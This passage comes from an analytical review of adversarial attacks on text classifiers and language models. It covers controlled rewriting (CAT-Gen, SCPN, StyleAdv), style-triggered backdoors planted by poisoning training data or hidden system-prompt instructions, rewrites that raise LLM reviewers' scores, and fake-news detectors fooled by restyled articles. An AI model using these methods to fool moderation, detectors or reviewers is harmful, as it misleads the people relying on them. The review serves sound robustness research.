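| "good fluffy, southern mystery" | "good fabric, no thin" |
| "not as predictable as some" | "not as predictable as pictured" |
| "promising ending" | "last well" |
| "i will probably read the rest of the series" | unchanged |

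"Fabric" would not appear in any list of synonyms for "mystery", and the words around it also changed to suit the new product. Most readers would probably still call the review positive, since the fabric is good and the garment lasts. If so, the target classifier made a mistake.

The rewrite is only partly about clothing, though. Reading the rest of a series makes no sense for clothes, and "predictable" is an odd word for a garment. The category classifier only has to score "clothing" above the nine other categories, and a word like "fabric" may be enough for that. Once the classifier is confident, the attribute loss does little to make the decoder fix the remaining words.

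The paper's system diagram gives another example, a positive review of a game that ends by saying how much fun it is. The kitchen version begins "i will play this pan for hours at a time", and the classifier labels it negative. "So much fun" has become "so much better", and the reviewer no longer wants to "get my case back". The true label of this text is hard to determine. It keeps the original sentence structure but doesn't describe any experience with a pan that a reader could judge as good or bad.

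The decoder can change words that bear on the sentiment, as it did in the knife-to-phone-case example. When it turned a negative book review into a kitchen review, "lacking in good directions" became "covered in good directions", and the classifier's answer changed from negative to positive. The rewrite still opens with a complaint about being less helpful than hoped, so its true label may well be negative, but one of the original complaints is now close to praise.

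### How often does the attack succeed?

The target classifier's accuracy fell from roughly 90% to roughly 78% as Wang and colleagues let the search use more categories. They conclude that searching over more attribute values produces stronger attacks.

The direction of this result follows from the method, because the search always takes the rewrite with the highest loss, and an additional category can only raise that maximum or leave it unchanged. Accuracy would fall even if product category had no special effect on the classifier and each rewrite had a small, independent chance of causing an error. If that chance were 1.5%, the probability of at least one error in nine rewrites would be 12.7% (1 − 0.985⁹ = 0.127). Wang and colleagues did not compare nine rewrites for different categories with nine ordinary paraphrases of the same review, which would be necessary to show that the category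 matters.

The 12-point fall from 90% accuracy is an attack success rate of about 13%. This is close to the 15.3% that Ahmed and colleagues found for single paraphrases in Bangla, although the language, data and classifiers all differ. Word substitution is far more successful against the same type of network. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut the accuracy of a WordCNN from 89.2% to 0.0% on IMDB film reviews and from 93.8% to 1.1% on Yelp reviews. Those reviews are much longer and offer more words to swap, but TextFooler also cut accuracy from 78.0% to 2.8% on film reviews averaging 20 words.

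Wang and colleagues add that filtering the outputs for successful attacks brings accuracy close to zero. This is true of any attack, because the filter keeps only the texts that the classifier gets wrong.

A low success rate is not a major drawback for a developer testing a classifier. If the failures are real, 13 in every 100 reviews would provide plenty to study. The low rate also suggests that most rewrites keep a recognisable sentiment, since for about 78% of the reviews, the classifier gave all nine rewrites the original label. However, some of those rewrites may have repeated much of the original, because copying was a problem during development.

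### Does low overlap mean diversity?

CAT-Gen's adversarial texts have a BLEU-4 score of 38.8 against the original reviews, compared with 68.9 for TextFooler and 64.3 for the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues. Wang and colleagues interpret the lower score as greater diversity, and it confirms that CAT-Gen produces texts that word substitution does not.

Neither this reading of the score nor the opposite one, which is usual in style transfer, is reliable alone. Copying the input scores a perfect 100, as *Style Transformer* (2019) confirms in its results, and a string of random words would score close to 0.

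BLEU does not distinguish necessary word changes from errors. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) points out that a system has to change words to change style. When a film becomes a garment, changing "mystery" to "fabric" is necessary and changing "lacking in" to "covered in" is an error, but both lower the score. Findings also differ on how well the score tracks human judgement. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023) lists one study that found a high correlation between BLEU against the source and human ratings of preserved content, and another that found a low one.

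The film example changes six of the review's 20 words and has a BLEU-4 score of about 57 if punctuation marks count as words, or about 54 if they do not. The adversarial texts as a whole score 38.8, so they differ considerably more from their originals than this example does. Some of the extra difference presumably comes from the new product's vocabulary and some may come from lost content, but the score does not show how much comes from each.

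For comparison, Xu and colleagues asked people to label their generator's output. In an early version, the adversarial texts overlapped with the originals far more than CAT-Gen's did, with a BLEU score of 65.9. Yet the two annotators confirmed the original sentiment in only 12% of a small sample, saw the opposite sentiment in 8%, and could not tell in the other 80%. Xu and colleagues then changed the training to discourage texts that the target classifier found extremely positive or negative, use word vectors that keep words with opposite meanings apart, and copy most words directly from the input. These changes raised the share with a confirmed label to 68%.

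That 12% shows that a generator of this type can keep most of a review's words and still lose its sentiment, but it is not an estimate for CAT-Gen, whose decoder was never trained to fool the target classifier. The generator behind that figure produced text with no clear sentiment, much like the review of the pan, more often than it reversed the sentiment.

### Are the texts more fluent?

Wang and colleagues measured fluency with three language models, one trained on a large collection of news text, one on Wikipedia articles and one on news from a translation competition. These are the perplexities (lower is more fluent):

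| Language model | TextFooler | Genetic search | CAT-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Google Billion Words) | 1853.7 | 964.3 | 729.5 |
| 2 (WikiText-103) | 1805.4 | 1188.5 | 868.7 |
| 3 (WMT news) | 336.7 | 479.9 | 358.9 |

The paper concludes that CAT-Gen's texts are more fluent. Results on the first two models support this, but on the third, TextFooler does slightly better, with 336.7 against CAT-Gen's 358.9. CAT-Gen beats the genetic search on all three models, so its advantage over that method is better supported.

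TextFooler's perplexity is two and a half times CAT-Gen's on the first language model but slightly below CAT-Gen's on the third, possibly because the models handle rare words differently. TextFooler often inserts an unusual near-synonym, and one improbable word can sharply raise the perplexity of a short review. A decoder trained on reviews tends to choose common words, which keeps perplexity low even when the sentence makes little sense.

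There is also no figure for the untouched reviews, so we can't tell whether 729.5 is close to normal for short, informal Amazon reviews or far above it. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* notes that nobody had established how well perplexity matches human judgements of rewritten text, and that a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense. Automatic measures of grammar can fail badly too. In *Elephant in the Room*, an earlier paper on how to evaluate adversarial texts, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tried a version of BERT trained to recognise acceptable sentences, and it rated strings of jumbled words as very acceptable.

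### Do the texts transfer, or have their labels changed?

The most striking results concern transfer. For each attack, Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 texts that had fooled the WordCNN. They then trained the WordCNN again and tested the new copy on these texts. They also tested an LSTM. The table gives the second classifier's accuracy, so lower means more transfer:

| Second classifier | TextFooler | Genetic search | CAT-Gen |
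|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained WordCNN | 84.7% | 82.9% | 49.3% |
| LSTM | 85.6% | 80.5% | 51.5% |

About half of CAT-Gen's texts fooled the second classifier, compared with 14% to 20% of the other attacks' texts. With 1,000 texts per attack, this gap is too large to be due to chance. The TextFooler figures also look sound, because Jin and colleagues found almost the same result on film reviews, where an LSTM correctly labelled 84.9% of the texts that fooled a WordCNN.

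Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that their attacks are more natural and meaningful. On this reading, word substitution exploits quirks of one trained network, and retraining removes most of them. CAT-Gen exposes associations that different classifiers learn from the same reviews, such as one between certain product words and complaints. These would survive retraining because they come from the data.

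That explanation is plausible, but at least two others fit the figures. One is that the attacks stop at different points. TextFooler and the genetic search stop as soon as the classifier's answer changes, which can leave a text just past the boundary between the labels. If retraining shifts the boundary slightly, the text will often end up back on the right side. CAT-Gen takes the rewrite with the highest loss of the nine, which may lie well past the boundary. If retraining raised P(positive) by 0.07 for every text, a TextFooler text at 0.48 would rise to 0.55 and no longer fool the classifier, while a CAT-Gen text at 0.35 would rise to 0.42 and still fool it. A fairer test would compare texts that fooled the first classifier by the same margin.

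The other explanation is that the correct labels of many texts had changed. Any good classifier would then predict the new labels, and the experiment would count this as transfer.

A rough calculation shows how many changed labels this would take. Suppose that the true label had changed in a share m of CAT-Gen's texts. A classifier with the usual accuracy of about 92% would give the old label to only 8% of them. Suppose also that the LSTM did as well on CAT-Gen's other texts as it did on TextFooler's. Its accuracy would then be:

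accuracy = (1 − m) × 85.6% + m × 8%

This equals the reported 51.5% when m is 44%. The same calculation for the retrained WordCNN gives 46%. So if a little under half of the successful texts had lost their label, that would account for CAT-Gen's whole advantage in transfer, and a smaller share would account for part of it.

The search concentrates such cases, so their share can reach 44% even if few rewrites reverse the sentiment. In the test with all categories, the classifier was wrong about a rewrite for some 22% of the reviews, or about 12% after subtracting the errors it would have made anyway. Forty-four per cent of these is between 5% and 10% of all reviews, so the figure could arise if one of the nine rewrites had reversed the sentiment for one review in ten or twenty.

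Texts with no clear sentiment would have a similar effect, because a classifier that has to label them positive or negative can only guess. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, very near CAT-Gen's 49.3% and 51.5%. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the texts that transferred best came from TYC, a white-box attack that replaces words one at a time, although its output was largely gibberish. BERT correctly labelled 68.7% of the texts from TYC's strongest setting, compared with 90.1% to 91.7% for the three other attacks. TYC also had by far the lowest BLEU score, 30.1. By Wang and colleagues' standards for overlap and transfer, TYC would have been the best of the four attacks.

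The film example and the perplexity scores indicate that CAT-Gen's texts are clearly better than gibberish. But *Elephant in the Room* argues that attacking a sentiment classifier is trivial if nobody checks that the labels are still correct, because one can replace "amazing" with "awful".

Wang and colleagues report no human check of the labels. They define the attributes as irrelevant to the label, and the abstract on Google's page for CAT-Gen includes the claim of "better task-label invariance guarantees", which does not appear in the published version. But defining an attribute as irrelevant does not guarantee that the text the decoder writes keeps its label. A human check like those Jin and colleagues and Alzantot and colleagues made on their own texts would have shown how much of the transfer came from real errors.

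## Can changing only the style or syntax of a sentence fool a classifier?

Attackers have fooled classifiers on a large share of texts by changing only syntax (grammatical structure) and, separately, by changing only style, but some of that success comes from trying many rewrites of each text. CAT-Gen has to change what a review is about, whereas these rewrites can, in principle, keep the whole meaning and therefore the true label.

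### Changing the syntax

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduces SCPN, a generator that takes a sentence and a target syntactic structure and writes a paraphrase with that structure. The attribute is syntax, and each structure is one of its values.

Training such a generator requires pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different structures. Iyyer and colleagues used a collection of over 50 million pairs produced by back-translation. Each pair consists of an English sentence with a known Czech counterpart and a machine translation of the Czech into English. The two often differ in structure, so nobody has to write paraphrases by hand. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, then works out the structure of each sentence.

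The parser represents a sentence as a tree. For "She drove home.", the top of the tree is a sentence (S). The next level has a noun phrase (NP, "She") and a verb phrase (VP, "drove home"), and lower levels divide these further. Each pair consists of two sentences, s₁ and s₂, and p₂ is the tree of s₂. SCPN receives s₁ and p₂ and learns to write s₂. It gets no words from the tree, so it has to take the content from s₁ and the structure from p₂.

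SCPN generates one word at a time. At each step, its decoder receives the previous word, a weighted average of the codes for the original sentence, and a weighted average of the codes for the target tree. The weights change from step to step, so the decoder can give more weight to the part of the tree it is filling in.

Few users could write out a whole parse tree, so they supply only its top two levels, called a template, such as S → NP VP. A second network expands the template into a full tree for SCPN. Iyyer and colleagues first tried giving SCPN the templates directly, but it often produced short, formulaic sentences that lost the original meaning.

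Some templates don't suit some sentences. One template turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief", but another turned it into "look at the time the thief comes". Iyyer and colleagues therefore used only the 20 most common templates and used an automatic measure to filter out rewrites that were too different from the original. Human raters judged 62.3% of the remaining rewrites to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% to be ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not to be paraphrases. Back-translation with no control over the syntax did about as well (65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%).

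The control was only partly reliable. When the parser analysed SCPN's output, 51.6% of the rewrites exactly matched the requested template.

### What did SCPN do to sentiment and entailment classifiers?

Iyyer and colleagues attacked two LSTM classifiers. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other judged whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) on SICK, a dataset of short, simple sentences. They rewrote each text ten times using randomly chosen templates. They counted a text as broken if the classifier was right about the original and wrong about at least one rewrite. For comparison, they did the same with the ten most probable back-translations.

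They also asked people to label 100 adversarial texts from each attack. The last column below is the product of the two measured figures:

| Task and attack | Texts broken | Validity | Genuine failures (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 32% |
| Film reviews, back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 14% |
| Entailment, SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 26% |
| Entailment, back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 17% |

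The CAT-Gen experiments lacked this kind of comparison. Both attacks had ten tries per text, and the one that deliberately varied the syntax fooled the classifier on more texts, so syntax seems to matter in itself. However, the ten most probable translations of a sentence tend to be similar, so back-translation may effectively have had fewer than ten tries. Iyyer and colleagues tried a method for making the translations more varied, but raters judged that 49% of its output were not paraphrases.

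One successful rewrite changed "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The words and meaning are almost the same, but the classifier labeled only the original correctly. A less convincing rewrite dropped "moody, heartbreaking" from a description of a film that also praised its natural style, either because SCPN's template had no place for the two adjectives or by mistake.

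Syntax can also mislead much larger models. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained the open language model OLMo-2 on several kinds of facts, such as a place's country or a work's genre, and always wrote each kind in its own sentence pattern. The largest version completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern used for another kind of fact.

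Shaib and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on sentiment, changing the instruction but not the text to be classified. They first sorted the instructions by whether GPT-4o had answered correctly with them, then replaced some words with synonyms. Accuracy was 69% with the instructions that had worked before and 36% with the others. Sorting the instructions this way would produce a gap even if syntax had no effect, so the OLMo-2 result is better evidence.

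### Removing one style and adding another

Style is a broader attribute than syntax. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, define it loosely as patterns of word choice and sentence construction that are distinct from the content. By this definition, turning praise into criticism is not a change of style. They found that when two earlier style-transfer systems made sentences more or less formal, raters accepted fewer than 25% of the results as paraphrases.

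Their own system, STRAP (Style Transfer via Paraphrasing), needs only a collection of texts in each style. For the Bible style, it works like this:

1. A paraphrasing model P rewrites each Bible sentence x in plainer wording, which gives z = P(x). This removes most of the style.
2. A second model, B, learns to recover x from z. Since z has lost the style, B has to learn to put it back.
3. To convert a new sentence s, STRAP first paraphrases it and then applies the Bible model: s′ = B(P(s)).

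For tweets, STRAP keeps P and replaces B with a model trained on tweets. All these models are further-trained versions of GPT-2, an early large language model.

The paraphraser must change the wording a lot, or traces of the old style will remain. Krishna and colleagues trained it on only 75,000 of the 50 million pairs in the collection that SCPN used. They removed pairs whose sentences shared too many words, had the shared words in much the same order, or differed too much in meaning. In a plot of a style classifier's vectors for sentences in different styles, the originals formed separate clusters but the paraphrases did not.

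The second model receives only the paraphrase, so it has no access to details the first model loses. This could be a weakness for an attack that depends on keeping the label.

### StyleAdv

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, turned STRAP into an attack called StyleAdv. StyleAdv rewrites a text in five styles (Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry and song lyrics) and runs the target classifier on each rewrite. If none fools the classifier, it changes STRAP's random seed to get new rewrites in the same styles and tries again. It runs the classifier at most 50 times per text, enough for ten rounds.

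If several rewrites fool the classifier, StyleAdv chooses the one that a sentence encoder rates as most similar to the original. This is more likely to preserve the label than choosing the rewrite with the highest loss, as CAT-Gen does, but the selection rule makes no difference when only one rewrite fools the classifier. StyleAdv also needs only the classifier's final labels, not its confidence scores.

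Qi and colleagues print one complete example. The original sentence from a film review calls the film an eye-opener for people who don't know about Pentecostal practices and "hell houses". The classifier labelled it positive, and only the tweet version changed the answer:

| Version | The praise | The intended viewers | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "it's an eye-opener" | "anyone unfamiliar with" | Positive |
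| Shakespeare | "a great eye-opener" | "any that knows not of" | Positive |
| Tweets | "This eye-opener is for" | "anyone who has no idea about" | Negative |
| Bible | "a great eye-opener" | "them that are unlearned in" | Positive |
| Poetry | "Great eye-opener" | "those who know not of" | Positive |
| Lyrics | "a great eye-opener" | "anyone who doesn't know about" | Positive |

Most readers would probably still call the tweet version positive, so this looks like a real error. But it is hard to blame the error on tweet style, because the sentence has no hashtag, abbreviation or slang. Any of three other differences could have caused it. The tweet version lacks the word "great", which is not in the original but which the other four rewrites all added. It contains the phrase "has no idea", which a classifier might associate with complaints. It also moves "eye-opener" from the main statement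 to the subject.

All five rewrites also dropped the word "houses", so the reference to a kind of theatrical show became "hell" or disappeared. STRAP probably dropped the word in the paraphrasing step that all the styles share.

### How often does StyleAdv succeed?

Qi and colleagues attacked three encoders that differ in size and design: BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT. They used three datasets: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), a hate-speech dataset with the labels "hateful" and "clean", and AG's News (news articles sorted into four topics). The encoders labelled between 88% and 93% of the original texts correctly. These are the attack success rates, with SCPN and the GAN attack of Zhao and colleagues for comparison:

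| Dataset | Attack | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | GAN | 26.4% | 39.4% | 47.5% |
| SST-2 | SCPN | 52.8% | 60.0% | 64.7% |
| SST-2 | StyleAdv | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate speech | SCPN | 6.6% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Hate speech | StyleAdv | 51.3% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| AG's News | SCPN | 33.0% | 30.9% | 51.0% |
| AG's News | StyleAdv | 58.4% | 80.7% | 89.5% |

The GAN attack appears only for SST-2 because Qi and colleagues could not train a usable version on the other two datasets.

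StyleAdv beat the other attacks in every case. On SST-2, it nearly always found a rewrite that changed the classifier's answer. But when people checked a sample of these rewrites, they confirmed the original sentiment in only about half, so the attack caused real errors much less often than it changed the answer.

The comparison with SCPN may also be unequal. All the attacks were limited to 50 runs, but StyleAdv can keep producing new rewrites by changing the seed. SCPN, as Iyyer and colleagues described it, has 20 templates and produces one rewrite for each. If Qi and colleagues used it that way, it ran out of rewrites before reaching the limit.

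StyleAdv's texts also scored better for fluency on SST-2. In the attacks on BERT, their perplexity was 228.7, compared with 553.2 for SCPN and 4,643.5 for the GAN attack. However, these scores come from GPT-2, and STRAP also consists of GPT-2 models, so the measure probably favours StyleAdv. The grammar check, which does not have this problem, found 1.15 errors in StyleAdv's texts and 3.20 in SCPN's.

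### Why is hate speech harder to attack?

Both SCPN and StyleAdv did worst on hate speech. Qi and colleagues guess that abusive words dominate the classifier's decision and are hard to replace by paraphrasing. For example, a slur can remain in a sentence rewritten in the style of the Bible, and the classifier can still detect it. In a film review, the sentiment may depend on milder expressions that a paraphraser readily changes.

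Some evidence from commercial services fits this guess. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that content-moderation services relied heavily on words that name social groups, and performed poorly on implicit hate speech or paraphrased names for the groups. Group names are different from insults, but in both cases a few words largely determine the decision. An attack that replaced those words would probably do better than one that only changed the style.

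Another possible reason is that the dataset also contains clean texts. A rewrite of a clean text has to look hateful to fool the classifier, and rewriting a sentence in the style of a poem or a tweet is unlikely to add an insult. Separate success rates for hateful and clean texts would help distinguish the two explanations.

DistilBERT was the easiest classifier to fool on SST-2 and AG's News but the hardest on hate speech, so the results don't show that any one classifier is generally weakest.

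### What do repeated tries do?

StyleAdv succeeds if any one of up to 50 rewrites fools the classifier. If each rewrite independently had the same probability p of doing so, the probability of at least one success in k tries would be:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each rewrite independently has a 5% chance of fooling the classifier (p = 5%), at least one succeeds 40% of the time in ten tries and 92% of the time in 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.923). A classifier that resists 95% of individual rewrites would therefore look very vulnerable under this attack. On the same assumption, StyleAdv's 91.5% success rate against BERT on SST-2 requires a 4.8% chance per rewrite, and its 31.0% against DistilBERT on hate speech requires 0.7%.

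Real tries are not independent, mainly because some texts are much easier to attack than others. One rewrite may be enough to fool the classifier on a review that it only just labels correctly, while 50 may not be enough on a review full of clear praise. Suppose that each rewrite has a 10% chance of success for half of the texts and no chance for the other half. The average is still 5%, but 50 tries now succeed on only 49.7% of the texts, because extra tries can't help with the second half.

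*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula, for language models that attempt the same problem repeatedly. If text i has its own probability pᵢ, the average success rate is:

P(success within k tries) = 1 − E[(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

E is the average over the texts. For the same average probability, this rate is never higher than the rate with one shared p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the gains from further tries can shrink quickly. The easy cases succeed early, so the remaining ones increasingly have a success probability near zero. In the example above, if the first ten rewrites of a text have failed, the chance that the next one works falls from 5% to 2.6%.

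Rewrites of the same text also share many features. Four of the five printed rewrites of the film review contain "great eye-opener", and if that phrase is enough to make the classifier label the review positive, more rewrites containing it won't help. Using several styles helps by making the rewrites more varied. If one style has a 25% chance of fooling the classifier on a given text and the other four have none, the average is again 5%, but ten rounds succeed 94% of the time. Differences between styles therefore help the attacker, unlike differences between texts, which reduce the overall success rate.

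Qi and colleagues did not compare StyleAdv with 50 plain paraphrases from STRAP's first model. That comparison would show how much of the success comes from style and how much from having many tries. Iyyer and colleagues' experiment with ten tries suggests that the choice of attribute value matters, but it tested syntax rather than style, and on an older type of classifier.

### One rewrite or many?

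A single change of style can have little effect on accuracy. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, asked 11 open models whether a table or figure supported a scientific claim. They had a language model rewrite each claim once, for example to improve its grammar or make its tone more cautious. Most models showed no significant drop in accuracy.

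The cautious rewrites did, however, raise the probability that each of the 11 models would answer that the evidence supported the claim, by roughly 2 to 9 percentage points. Some of this may be reasonable, since "approximately 46.6%" is slightly easier to support than "46.6%". A shift of this size changes the answer only for claims near the decision boundary, but an attacker with many tries can search for rewrites that shift the probability further.

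A search can also fool large language models. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used StyleAdv to change passages in scientific papers that language models were reviewing and scoring. The attack succeeded on 82% to 92% of papers against four models, including GPT-4o, after an average of 25 to 32 queries.

An attack in this experiment succeeded if it raised the total of eight scores, such as originality and clarity, by at least one point. This is easier than changing a label, because a small change in one score is enough. An attack that introduced typing errors instead of changing the style succeeded on 81% to 91% of papers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the scores are unstable than that the models have a particular weakness for style.

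Developers now use syntax and style rewrites in general tests of language models. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a set of tests for GPT models, includes film-review sentences rewritten as tweets, Bible verses and poetry. *aiXamine* (2025), a testing platform, includes texts produced by SCPN. These tests use a fixed set of rewrites, which is easier for a model to handle than an attacker who keeps trying new ones until one works.

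### Style as a hidden trigger

The attacks above look for weaknesses in a finished classifier, whereas in a backdoor attack the attacker creates a weakness by interfering with training. Qi and colleagues' version, StyleBkd, rewrites some of the training texts in the style of the Bible and gives them the label the attacker wants, such as "positive". The trained classifier then gives that label to other texts in the Bible style. Against BERT on SST-2, this worked on 94.7% of texts, with one rewrite each and no search, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 91.7% to 88.6%. A backdoor can also be triggered by syntax. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests its defence on an attack that uses SCPN to give the poisoned training texts a rare sentence structure.

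Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, used a language model instead of STRAP to rewrite texts. In their classification tests, they hid instructions and examples for the trigger style in the target model's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's text) instead of retraining the model. With the Bible style as the trigger, seven language models gave the attacker's label to an average of 96.7% of the rewritten news articles. This rate measures how well the models recognise a style and follow a hidden instruction about it, so it is not comparable with StyleAdv's success rates.

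## What happens when a language model rewrites a text in another style or tone?

A language model can rewrite a news article in another style from a one-line instruction. Such rewrites have lowered the F1 scores of fake-news detectors, the best-studied target, by between almost nothing and 38 points. Most of these experiments use one rewrite per attribute value, so repeated attempts like StyleAdv's can't explain the drops.

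### A prompt instead of a trained generator

CAT-Gen needed 60,000 labelled reviews for each category. With a language model, the attribute value is a phrase in the instruction, such as "CNN" or "sensational", so a new value requires no training or example texts.

Prompting a language model also gives the attacker less control than CAT-Gen, which used a classifier during training to check whether the output suited the new category. Prompting includes no such check, and nothing measures what else has changed. A publisher's name describes an attribute only loosely, because it covers vocabulary, tone, the order of the facts and the length of the article. Any of these could be why a detector fails on the rewrite.

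Researchers have made their rewriting prompts more precise over time. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite an article "using the style of" a named publisher. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, asked for a positive, negative or neutral version and told the model not to change any facts. The prompts in *MANTIS* (2026), a benchmark whose English rewrites come from GPT-5-mini, name one property to change and list what must stay the same, including names, numbers, dates, negations and the degree of certainty.

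### Fake news in CNN's style

The fake-news detectors in these experiments label an article "real" or "fake" from its text alone and can't look anything up. The true label depends on whether the article's claims are true, so a rewrite that preserves the claims doesn't change it. Style still correlates with the label, because reputable outlets tend to write more soberly than fabricators.

Wu and colleagues reversed this correlation by having GPT-3.5 rewrite fake news in the style of CNN and real news in the style of the *National Enquirer*, a US tabloid. They used three datasets, each half real and half fake: PolitiFact (450 articles on politics), GossipCop (7,916 articles on celebrities) and LUN (7,500 articles, in which the fake half consists of satire, hoaxes and propaganda).

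They tested 13 detectors. Ten were trained on labelled news, including BERT and RoBERTa, a later encoder of the same kind. The other three were language models that classified from a prompt. All 13 did worse on the rewritten articles. These are the smallest and largest losses, in points of F1:

| Detectors | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten trained detectors | 8.7 to 15.3 | 2.6 to 5.9 | 13.1 to 31.8 |
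| Three prompted language models | 20.7 to 29.9 | 9.1 to 27.8 | 11.4 to 38.3 |

LLaMA2-13B, an open language model, lost the most, falling from 71.0 to 32.6 on LUN. A detector that called every article fake would score 33.3 on a balanced test set, so 32.6 could come from giving nearly every article the same label. LLaMA2's score of 25.8 on GossipCop is too low for that explanation, so it must have mislabelled most of the articles there.

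Wu and colleagues suggest that the trained detectors' performance fell most on LUN because satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a distinctive style, which detectors learn to depend on in training. Styles in GossipCop are less distinctive, and the trained detectors' performance fell little there.

Wu and colleagues then varied the publishers. For the three language models, replacing CNN with the *New York Times* changed F1 by less than two points, while replacing the *National Enquirer* with *The Sun*, a British tabloid, raised it by 2 to 21 points. Only the real articles differ between the *Enquirer* and *Sun* versions, so real articles misclassified as fake must have caused much of the drop in F1. GPT-3.5 presumably wrote more luridly when imitating the *Enquirer*. It may also have exaggerated the claims, in which case "fake" was sometimes the correct label.

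Someone who spreads fake news has an obvious reason to make it read like a CNN story. Few people would rewrite real news as a tabloid story to get it flagged, so that half of the attack mainly tests whether the detector wrongly flags honest tabloid writing.

### Changing the sentiment

Tahmasebi and colleagues tried to change only the sentiment of news articles. Earlier research had linked negative sentiment to fake news, so they first made real articles negative and fake articles positive. RoBERTa's F1 score fell from 81.3 to 59.8 on PolitiFact and from 74.1 to 58.0 on GossipCop. Two prompted language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, lost only 4 to 5.5 points. Their scores had less room to fall, since Qwen2.5 scored 58.4 on the original PolitiFact articles and 46.8 on the original GossipCop articles.

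In Wu and colleagues' results, by contrast, the prompted models generally lost more performance than the trained ones, so neither kind of detector is safer in general.

In a second test, Tahmasebi and colleagues produced positive, negative and neutral versions of every article, real or fake, and had Llama 3.1 classify the originals and all three versions. On PolitiFact, its F1 was 72.7 for the originals, 68.9 for the negative versions, 64.2 for the positive ones and 59.3 for the neutral ones. The model was more likely to call neutral articles real and to call positive or negative ones fake, whereas the researchers had expected positive articles to pass as real and only negative ones to look fake. They conclude that neutral rewrites are the hardest for a detector to classify.

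### Wrong and still confident

A detector that misclassifies an article with low confidence can pass it to a human reviewer. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, therefore measured confidence as well as accuracy. They tested three open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (LLaMA-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) on the rewritten articles that Wu and colleagues had published. None of the models had been trained for the task.

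A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Singh and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. They grouped the answers into ten bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a detector is 90% confident about 60 articles and gets 54 right, and 70% confident about 40 articles and gets 20 right. The gaps are 0 and 0.2, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

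LLaMA-3 classified 86.9% of the original LUN articles correctly, with a calibration error of only 0.016. On the rewritten articles, its accuracy fell to about 49% and its calibration error rose to 0.335, averaged over the four combinations of publishers. Across all nine pairs of model and dataset, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, and calibration error rose by between 0.23 and 0.35.

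LLaMA-3's average confidence fell slightly, from at least 85% on the original LUN articles to at most about 82% on the rewritten ones. The upper bound holds because average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the calibration error. This drop of a few points is too small to be a useful warning that accuracy fell by 38 points.

Singh and colleagues also traced how the answer forms inside each model by converting the internal state after each layer into a provisional answer. On original articles, the answer appeared in the upper layers, around layer 22 of 32 in the larger networks. Confidence first rose above accuracy, and the last layers then lowered it to match. On the rewritten articles, accuracy stayed at or below chance in the upper layers while confidence remained high.

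The most damaging combination of publishers reduced every model's accuracy to between 31% and 41% on every dataset, which is worse than chance. On a balanced test set, a detector scores below 50% only if it calls real articles fake more often than it calls fake articles fake. The attack gave the two groups opposite styles, so style is the obvious cause. But Singh and colleagues did not report errors separately for real and fake articles, so the low scores could come mainly from fake articles that passed, mainly from real articles the models flagged, or from both.

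### Are neutral or sensational rewrites more damaging?

Singh and colleagues also compared tones directly, and their result seems to contradict that of Tahmasebi and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' data include four GPT-3.5 rewrites of each training article, real or fake, in an objective, a neutral, a sensational and an emotionally triggering tone. Across all models and datasets, the objective and neutral rewrites changed calibration error by −0.03 to +0.10, and accuracy on GossipCop rose slightly. The sensational and emotional rewrites raised calibration error by 0.22 to 0.40 and cut accuracy to between 0.58 and 0.83 of its original value.

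So one team found neutral rewrites hardest and the other found them almost harmless. Tahmasebi and colleagues published the number of answers that changed in each direction, which explains much of the difference. The following counts for Llama 3.1 on GossipCop (792 real and 792 fake articles) come from adding up their figures:

| Version | Real articles called real | Fake articles called fake | All correct | F1 |
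|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 633 | 267 | 900 | 54.4 |
| Neutral | 630 | 201 | 831 | 48.7 |
| Positive | 391 | 438 | 829 | 52.3 |
| Negative | 361 | 505 | 866 | 54.3 |

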